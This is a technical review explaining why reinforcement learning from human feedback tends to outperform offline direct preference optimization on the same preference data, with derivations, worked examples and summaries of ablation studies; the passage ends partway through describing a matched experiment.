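# Why Reinforcement Learning Beats Offline Fine-Tuning on Preferences: The Competing Explanations

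## Learning from preferences, offline and online

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They add preference learning because much of what people want from an answer is hard to specify and laborious to demonstrate, but most people can choose which of two answers they prefer.

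Developers have two main ways of using such judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two stages: developers first fit a separate model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, for which OpenAI fitted the scoring model on about 33,000 prompts and ran the reinforcement learning on about 31,000. The alternative drops the scoring model and fits the language model directly to the judgments, much as one would train a classifier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO). Both methods can start from the same judgments, and both aim at the same mathematical objective.

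### Comparisons and reward models

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) map the text so far to the state, the next token to the action and the full output to the trajectory. Preference training usually scores only the finished response, so it is often simpler to treat the whole response as one action. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training begins.

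A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one of them as preferred. Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other. Labelers disagree with each other and with themselves, so a theory of comparisons has to allow for noise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has an underlying reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in reward:

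P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 0.5. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred with probability 0.73, and if they differ by 2, with probability 0.88. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of reward. The model also assumes that all the labelers share a single reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters, though they use it for most of their analysis.

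A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model, remove the final layer that outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number for the prompt and the complete response. They then choose the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, which means minimizing the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

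This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in score. The policy and reward model usually share an architecture, and Swamy and colleagues observe that they often also share a dataset and a starting checkpoint (a saved set of network weights).

### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, one might simply look for the policy with the highest average score. That would be unwise, since the reward model is accurate only on responses resembling those in its training data, and a policy free to wander will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Unrestrained training can also collapse the policy onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

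maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E averages over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β sets the penalty's weight, so a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point.

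This problem has an exact solution if π may be any distribution at all. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign turns it into the task of minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the quantity to be minimized leaves KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

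Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing it by Z gives the fifth. Response C goes from least likely to most likely, but A keeps a probability of 0.18 because reducing it to zero would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward. Halving β to 0.5 would raise C to 0.80 and cut A to 0.04. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler comparing C with B picks C with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73.

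We can't fill in such a table for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z(x) sums over all of them. We also can't differentiate the average reward in the ordinary way, because generating text involves discrete random choices. Two-stage RLHF therefore uses a policy-gradient algorithm, which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above a baseline while lowering the rest. The score is the reward minus the penalty, r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

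In the example, training begins at the reference policy, where the penalty is zero and the average score is 0.7. A scores 0.7 below that average, B 0.3 above it and C 1.3 above it, so training shifts probability from A towards C. As the policy shifts, the penalty on C grows and A begins to receive a bonus. At the optimal policy, all three responses have the same penalized score, log Z = 1.03, so the policy stops changing.

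The classic algorithm of this kind is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. To limit how far these steps move the model, it tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the batch was drawn. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. PPO usually also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the expected score, which serves as the baseline.

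### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the formula for π_opt and reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In that difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel:

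P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π_opt(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_opt(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

The reward has disappeared from the formula, leaving a prediction about human choices in terms of two policies, one of them known. DPO puts the policy under training, π, in the place of π_opt and fits it by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))

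This is the reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the policy's implicit reward. For the optimal policy in the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the true rewards minus log Z, so consecutive rewards still differ by exactly 1.

Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the update is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the other response being preferred. Suppose C wins 73% of a large number of comparisons with B. At the reference policy, both implicit rewards are zero and every comparison has a weight of 0.5, so the majority moves the policy towards C. At the optimal policy, each comparison that C won has a weight of 0.27 and each that B won has a weight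 of 0.73, so the updates in the two directions cancel and the policy stops changing.

DPO needs only the log-probabilities of responses already in the dataset. Much of its appeal is that it doesn't require fitting a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

### What "online" bundles together

DPO and two-stage RLHF differ in the source of the responses, the source of the labels, and the loss. Researchers commonly describe DPO as offline and two-stage RLHF as online, as if they differed in only one way.

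Offline training uses responses from a fixed dataset. If another model wrote them, they differ from the policy's own responses even at the start of training. If the reference policy wrote them, the policy still drifts away from them as it learns. On-policy training avoids both mismatches by sampling new responses from the current policy. In the three-response example, two independent draws include C at least once 36% of the time under the reference policy and 78% of the time under the optimal policy. As on-policy training progresses, more of its comparisons therefore include C, while the proportion in a fixed dataset stays the same.

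A newly sampled response needs a label, which can come from a reward model fitted to the original comparisons or from a source of new judgments, such as a person, a stronger language model, or a program that checks answers.

The DPO loss does not require offline data. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an online version that repeats three steps: sample two responses from the current policy, ask a large language model which is better, and take one gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the same formula as for offline DPO, except that the pair comes from the current policy. The policy's parameters now affect which responses are sampled as well as the loss on them, but Guo and colleagues differentiate only the loss, treating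 the sampled pair and its label as constants. A reward model can replace the large language model as annotator by marking the higher-scoring response as preferred.

| Method | Responses | Labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | Original comparisons | DPO |
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | Current policy | Reward model fitted to the original comparisons | Policy gradient |
| Online DPO, same data | Current policy | Reward model fitted to the original comparisons | DPO |
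| Online DPO, new labels | Current policy | People, a stronger model or a checker | DPO |

Comparing offline DPO with PPO mixes all three changes, and running PPO offline does not easily separate them, because PPO is designed for samples from the current policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use the same loss, IPO, both online and offline, which removes the effect of the loss from the comparison. IPO is a relative of DPO that uses a squared error to pull the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target.

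Papers differ in how they use "on-policy" and "online". Zhao and colleagues use "on-policy" only to describe the source of the responses, and note that "online" in reinforcement learning usually refers to whether fresh interaction continues during training. Some methods fall between offline and online. Iterative DPO, for instance, generates and labels a whole batch of responses, trains on it, and then repeats these steps with the updated model.

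### The same data or new labels

The source of the labels matters most for explaining the advantage of online training. Same-data online training gets its labels from a reward model fitted to the comparisons that the offline method used, while new-label online training collects further judgments during training. Guo and colleagues count both as online feedback, but they point out that a reward model fitted to old responses must score new ones unlike those it learned from. *D2PO* (2024), which proposes a variant of DPO, describes same-data methods as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences.

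New-label training has the potential advantage of providing more information. If the policy produces a kind of response that the dataset lacked, a labeler can judge its quality. Exploration, which means trying unfamiliar responses to learn about them, is therefore a natural explanation in this setting. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes this type of training, with an annotator labeling each new batch from the updated policy. Its account does not automatically apply to same-data training, where a reward model can score an unfamiliar response only by extrapolating from the comparisons it was trained on. Sampling more responses then provides more information about the reward model, but not about what people prefer.

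Gaps in the data matter in both settings, but new labels can fill them. In same-data training the gaps remain, so what matters is how each method behaves inside them. Training on the policy's own responses might help regardless of who supplies the labels. Three further explanations concern the reward model and so apply chiefly to same-data training. The first is that reward models generalize better than the implicit rewards of policies. The second is misspecification. If the model class cannot represent the true reward or the best policy, the two methods may settle on different approximations. The third is the generation–verification gap. Judging a response can be simpler than producing a good one, so a reward model would learn more than a policy from the same comparisons.

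Offline and online learning are less distinct than their names suggest. A reward model built on a larger language model than the policy adds knowledge from its earlier training, even if both are trained on the same comparisons. Some developers also collect new comparisons partway through a run. A clean same-data test gives both methods the same comparisons and the same starting model.

In published comparisons, RLHF, which first fits a reward model and then trains a policy against it, has usually produced a better model than offline fine-tuning. This is puzzling when both methods learn from the same preference dataset. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that acts in its environment observes true rewards, so it is expected to beat one limited to old records. Tang and colleagues stress that RLHF has no such access, since its reward model comes from the dataset the offline method already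 has. Swamy and colleagues make the point with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Fitting a reward model can therefore only lose information about people's preferences, and sampling from the policy cannot add any. Under idealized conditions, the two methods provably arrive at the same policy.

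## Why the two routes should give the same policy

RLHF and DPO both fit the same comparisons by maximum likelihood. RLHF then converts its reward model into a policy, and if that conversion loses nothing, training a reward model first neither helps nor hurts. Swamy and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions, so any real advantage for RLHF on the same data has to come from an assumption that fails in practice.

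### Both stages as projections

The proofs treat each stage of RLHF as a projection. Projecting a distribution onto a set means finding the member of the set closest to it, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), averages log(target/model) over draws from the target. It is large when the model gives little probability to something the target often produces. Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), averages log(model/target) over draws from the model. It is large when the model often produces something the target rarely produces.

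Reward fitting is a forward-KL projection of the observed labels onto the predictions that reward models can make. If C beat B in 6 of 10 comparisons, the target for that pair is 60% for C. The forward KL from the labels to the reward model's predictions equals the average logistic loss minus a quantity that depends only on the labels, so minimizing one minimizes the other. DPO makes the same kind of projection, but onto the predictions given by policies' implicit rewards.

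The reinforcement learning stage is a reverse-KL projection. The derivation of π_opt showed that maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π_opt). This is still true when π is restricted to the policies that a particular network can represent, so reinforcement learning amounts to finding the representable policy closest to π_opt.

Both kinds of projection return the target itself if it lies inside the set, because the divergence is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The equivalence proofs rely on this. The two projections can give different results if the target lies outside the set.

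### The equivalence theorems

Let Π be the set of policies that the network can represent, and R the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. The simplest theorem sets β to 1 and drops the reference policy, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness (entropy). A policy's implicit reward is then just log π(y | x). Swamy and colleagues assume that R consists of exactly these functions, one for each policy in Π. The proof takes three steps:

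1. Both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. If π̂ is the policy that direct maximum likelihood selects, the fitted reward is log π̂.
2. The optimal policy for a reward is proportional to its exponential. The exponential of log π̂ is π̂, which already sums to 1, so the optimal policy is π̂.
3. π̂ belongs to Π, so projecting it onto Π leaves it where it is.

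An ordinary reward model's scores for a prompt can also all shift by the same constant, while log-probabilities can't. This shift doesn't change the final policy, because it cancels when two responses are compared and normalization removes it in step 2.

A further theorem adds back the reference policy and so covers DPO itself. DPO's implicit reward is now log π − log π_ref, while R still contains the functions log π, so the two methods no longer search the same set. If reward fitting finds log π̂, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref × π̂, which the network may be unable to represent. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a realizability assumption, which requires Π to contain the policies that would fit the data best if any policy were allowed. They need this assumption because they match the classes using log π. If R instead contains DPO's own implicit rewards, β log(π/π_ref), the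 three steps hold with the reference policy included and no extra assumption.

We can check this with the three-response example, where the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. Suppose labelers compare B with A ten times and choose B seven times, then compare C with B ten times and choose C six times.

- **Two-stage RLHF.** The best-fitting reward gap between B and A is log(7/3) = 0.85, and between C and B it is log(6/4) = 0.41. With A's reward set to 0, the exponentials of the three rewards are 1, 2.33 and 3.5. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, and dividing by their sum gives a policy of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37.
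- **DPO.** The implicit rewards must have the same gaps. That requires π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5) × (7/3) = 1.4 and π(C)/π(B) = (0.2/0.3) × (6/4) = 1. The only probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 1.4 are 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37.

The optimal policy for the true rewards gives C a probability of 0.53. Both methods miss this by the same amount because the small sample understates how often people prefer C. If the sample matched the true win rate of 73% for each pair, both would find the optimal policy. The theorem therefore holds even when the data are scarce and inaccurate.

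Swamy and colleagues add that the theorem holds whatever responses the dataset covers. This is correct, but two training runs can still end at different policies when the data leaves a response's reward undetermined. Suppose the dataset has no comparisons involving C. The labels still fix π(B)/π(A) at 1.4, but they don't determine C's reward. A reward model that scores C at 0 leads to a policy that gives C a probability of 0.14, and one that scores C at 2 leads to 0.55. Both fit the data equally well, and DPO has the same range of best fits. In the version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2026, Swamy and colleagues state the theorem as an equality between the two routes' full sets of optima.

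Unanimous labels cause a related problem. If C wins every comparison with B, a wider reward gap always fits better, so neither method has a best fit and the result depends on when training stops. A dataset with one label per pair has nearly the same problem if the model is large enough to fit every label.

### A tie without matching classes

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They allow reward models and policies to express different functions, but assume that R contains the true reward, that Π contains the optimal policy for that reward, and that labels are unlimited. Reward fitting then recovers the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning turns it into the best policy. DPO finds the same policy because no other policy predicts the labels better.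 The methods agree here because both find the best policy, whereas with matching classes they agree even if neither does.

Shi and colleagues doubt that these conditions often hold. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, and networks of such different sizes may not have the same limits.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the optimal RLHF policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A strong KL penalty can break this condition. In the example, raising β to 4 makes the optimal probabilities 0.412, 0.317 and 0.271, so A remains the most likely response even though labelers prefer both other responses to it.

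The two methods are still equivalent here. With β = 4 and the true win rates, DPO requires 4 × [log(π(B)/π(A)) − log(0.3/0.5)] = 1, so π(B)/π(A) is about 0.77, the same as in the RLHF policy. DPO starts from an identity that holds whichever response is more likely. Yang and colleagues also say that DPO widens the margin between responses, while RLHF settles at a fixed margin. DPO's margin grows without limit only when the labels are one-sided, and such labels push a fitted reward model in the same direction. Their example is better read as a weakness of the shared objective, since a heavy penalty preserves the reference policy's flaws under either method. They also worry that DPO's gradients fade before the policy has moved far enough, but that is a separate optimization problem, and the theorems assume perfect optimization.

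### What a reward model can add

The data processing inequality leads to a similar conclusion without any assumption about model classes. It concerns mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it for a source W, data X collected from that source, and anything Y computed from X:

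I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Let W be what people prefer and X the comparisons. The inequality still holds if the computation involves random choices, provided they are connected to W only through X. The reward model, the responses that the policy samples during training and their scores all derive from X, so the inequality covers each of them.

Suppose a reward model learns from the ten comparisons above that C beats B 60% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. If it labels 1,000 new pairs according to that probability, C will win about 600. An analyst who mistook these labels for human judgments would put the standard error at about 1.5 percentage points instead of 15, but the estimate would still be around 60%.

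Swamy and colleagues argue that any information the reward model retains from its earlier training on text comes from the base model, which the offline method also starts from. They add that a fixed reward model already determines the best policy. In principle, one could compute that policy without sampling, by working backwards from complete responses to find the value of each partial one. On this view, sampling only helps compute the policy and adds no new evidence.

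### Self-play on demonstrations

Swamy and colleagues give another case in which a model's own samples contribute nothing, this time using demonstrations instead of comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of human-written answers. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), pairs each human answer with one sampled from the model and trains the model to prefer the human answer, using a loss much like DPO's.

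The theorem concerns a simplified SPIN with a linear loss, which simply subtracts one implicit reward from the other, and with samples from the current policy. Its gradient has two parts. One raises the log-probability of the human answers, exactly as SFT does. The other lowers the log-probability of the sampled answers, and it averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1:

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

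Suppose A, B and C each have an adjustable score (a logit) that determines their probability. At the reference policy, half of the samples are A, and the update for each of these lowers A's logit by 0.5. The other half are B or C, and lowering the probability of either one raises A's logit by 0.5. These changes cancel on average, as do the changes to the logits of B and C. Linear SPIN therefore has the same expected gradient as SFT, whatever the model class.

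Practical SPIN replaces the linear loss with a logistic one, because the linear loss has no lower bound and training could push the scores of sampled answers towards minus infinity. It draws samples once per round from a frozen copy of the model. At the first step of a round, every pair has equal weight and the expected gradient is still proportional to that of SFT. After that, the weights differ between pairs and the samples no longer come from the current model, so the cancellation no longer holds. The SPIN paper proves that, under suitable conditions, the process stops only when the policy matches the distribution of the demonstrations, which is also SFT's target. SPIN was proposed for models that further SFT fails to improve. Because the two methods share a target, any gain must come from how training proceeds.

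### What the inequality leaves open

The data processing inequality limits how much a learner could know about people's preferences, but either method may fall short of that limit. RLHF can lose information while fitting its reward model and still produce the better policy, if DPO leaves more of the information in the same comparisons unused.

Mutual information also ignores the cost of computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in code. The encrypted text has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader without that computation learns almost nothing from it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

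I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve on Y when given X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. Decrypting the message increases I_V. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this as processing that makes existing information more usable without creating any, which is a better description than Xu and colleagues' "violation" of the data processing inequality. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but a network of fixed size that trains for a fixed number of steps faces tighter limits than the inequality imposes.

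Finzi and colleagues make a similar argument using AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so self-play added no information in the classical sense, but knowing the rules doesn't make anyone a strong player. A reward model likewise determines its best policy without making that policy easy to find. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess are exact, while a reward model inherits the errors in its data.

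What a network learns also depends on the form in which it receives information. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on records of chess games in two formats that contain the same information, one with the moves before the final board position and one with the board first. By their measure, models given enough computation learned more structure from the board-first format, even though they predicted it less accurately.

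Reward models also differ in form from policies, whose implicit rewards are sums of per-token log-probabilities. If both can express the same functions, the same function fits best in either form, but gradient descent can reach a different one because training starts from a particular checkpoint, takes a limited number of steps and tends to favor simple functions. The inequality therefore can't rule out that RLHF extracts more from the comparisons, though none of this proves that it does.

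### Which explanation denies which premise

The argument that the two routes should give the same policy uses several premises, though some versions don't need all of them. Under each rival explanation, at least one of these premises is false.

| Premise | What it contributes | Explanation that denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models and policies can express the same functions | Both methods have the same best fits | Misspecification; generation–verification gap |
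| The true reward and the best policy lie within their classes | With unlimited labels, both methods find the best policy even if the classes differ | Misspecification |
| The comparisons single out one best fit | Equal sets of best fits become equal policies | Gaps in the data; better generalization by reward models |
| Optimization is exact | Each method reaches a best fit | Effect of training on one's own responses |
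| Nobody supplies new labels | Both methods have the same evidence about people | Exploration |

The generation–verification gap belongs in the first row because its proponents argue that RLHF in effect searches a smaller set of policies. They accept that the two classes may contain the same functions in principle, but argue that learning favors simple reward models. Better generalization by reward models shares a row with gaps in the data because those gaps leave several answers possible, and a reward model may choose among them better than a policy does.

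A clean same-data test enforces the last premise and approximates the first. The other three are harder to guarantee for a real language model.

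## Which parts of the pipeline produce the advantage

Replacing DPO with PPO changes several things at once, and developers who make the switch often change their data and prompts too. Researchers have varied one part of the pipeline at a time to find out which of these changes helps.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared four components: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The study started from Tülu 2 13B, an open fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8 across the categories.

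The choice of preference data mattered most. With DPO as the algorithm, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The lowest score came from 2024 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, and the highest came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate ratings for several qualities of each response. Dataset size made little difference. Training on 9,270 comparisons from HelpSteer gave an average score of 58.0, and training on 158,530 from HH-RLHF gave 58.1.

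Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets. For each one, they trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used and sampled responses to the same prompts. PPO had the higher average on all five. Its overall lead was 0.7 points, which is small but statistically significant.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead in coding | PPO's lead in safety | PPO's lead in truthfulness |
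|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO's average lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe. In coding, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 45.1 to 43.5 on average, while PPO raised it to 46.4, so just over half of PPO's lead comes from the drop under DPO. PPO also made models more likely to reason step by step on math problems, which may explain its 1.3-point lead in reasoning.

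A better reward model improved PPO only slightly. Ivison and colleagues tested reward models with best-of-16, in which the reward model picks one of 16 responses from the starting model. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the gain over the starting model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But it raised PPO's score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of a five-point rise on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. Much of the reward model's extra accuracy therefore did not improve the policy, which is a problem for any explanation of PPO's lead that relies on reward model accuracy.

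Adding math and coding prompts to PPO's training slightly lowered the average score, from 62.8 to 62.4 with the larger reward model. New prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. Training on GSM8K's training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%.

Ivison and colleagues therefore rank preference data first, then the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This order depends partly on the alternatives they tried, and their 14 datasets include some that no developer would choose. But the same order holds within their best recipe, where DPO on UltraFeedback added 4.2 points to the starting model, PPO added another 1.2, and the larger reward model added 0.6.

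This design rules out differences in the starting model, the human or synthetic labels, and the prompts. The loss, the labels and the source of responses still vary together, and PPO also uses more computation.

### The quality of the PPO implementation

In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks even though the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academic versions of PPO were poorly tuned. They began with a plain version that used batches of 64 and added three changes in turn:

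- **Advantage normalization** rescales the advantages within each batch to a common spread. An advantage is the amount by which a sample's score exceeds the baseline.
- **Larger batches** make each update less noisy.
- **A moving reference policy** slowly follows the policy under training, so the KL penalty restrains it less.

The table shows results for dialogue, using Llama 2 7B, and for APPS, a set of programming problems, using Code Llama 34B. A public reward model, not used in training, scored the dialogue. The APPS columns show the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

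| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On introductory programming problems, plain PPO cut the success rate by more than half, and adding the three changes then more than doubled that reduced rate. A researcher who tested only plain PPO would have concluded that PPO hurts performance. The changes hardly affected dialogue, where even plain PPO beat DPO's score of 0.611. Careful tuning can therefore reveal an advantage on hard tasks, but it doesn't explain PPO's lead in dialogue.

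Xu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO on dialogue, with a learned reward model labeling the policy's own responses. It scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat offline DPO's 42% to 30%, with the rest tied, and iterative DPO's 36% to 28%. Most of PPO's lead over offline DPO on this task seems to come from the fresh responses and the reward model, which iterative DPO also has.

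DPO's results on a safety dataset varied greatly with the starting model and the choice of preference pairs. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning the model further on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%, but made the answers much less helpful. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, though its answers were also less helpful than PPO's. The gap between DPO and PPO can therefore depend on how closely the preference data resembles what the model would write.

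The programming results bear less directly on the same-data puzzle. Xu and colleagues rewarded PPO according to whether each new program passed its tests, which is information that no fixed set of comparisons contains. Iterative DPO also trained on test results for the model's own programs, yet it scored 34.2% on introductory APPS problems, lower than the starting model. At the time, this suggested a problem with the DPO loss itself.

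### The loss or the fresh responses

Later experiments suggest that the advantage doesn't come from the loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same DPO loss and varied how often they updated the model that generated the training responses. In offline training, the starting model generated all the responses. In fully online training, they copied the latest weights into the generating model after every step. They also ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that avoids the need for a value function by sampling several responses to a prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group average.

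They trained separate models for math, where a program checked the final answer, and for general instructions, where an existing public reward model ranked the responses. The general-instruction scores below use GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
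| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Fully online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and both clearly beat offline DPO. The DPO loss can therefore work well on tasks with checkable answers, so the failures Xu and colleagues saw seem specific to their setup. The responses also don't need to come from the very latest version of the model. On Math500, updating the generator only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it every step.

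Among offline methods, too, the choice of loss or implicit reward seems to matter less than whether the method compares two responses or scores each one separately, according to experiments in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms Are a Blur*.

Lanchantin and colleagues use the same starting model and labeler for their offline and online DPO runs, so the runs differ mainly in how recently the responses were generated. Some runs also updated the reference policy along with the generator, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. More importantly for the same-data puzzle, a checker and an existing reward model supplied the labels, so each fresh response gave the learner a new judgment as well as a new example.

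The gap also isn't universal. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares two methods for training Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to interpret search queries. GR-DPO built preference pairs from responses the starting model had generated in advance, while GRPO sampled from the current policy. The choice of method made little difference when the reward measured only search quality, but GRPO became unstable when the reward combined several components. Offline responses from the starting model may be nearly enough for a task this narrow, because the policy has less room to drift away from them.

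### A matched comparison on the same data

Swamy and colleagues designed their experiments to keep new information out. They trained models from Pythia, a family of small open models from 2023, to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. They first fine-tuned a starting model on human-written summaries, then trained it further in two ways.

Offline DPO made one pass over the human comparisons. Online DPO first fitted a reward model to those comparisons, beginning from the same starting model. It then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the starting model, ranked them with the reward model, and kept the top and bottom ones as the preferred and rejected responses. The policy trained on these pairs with the same DPO loss, hyperparameters and number of steps as the offline run.

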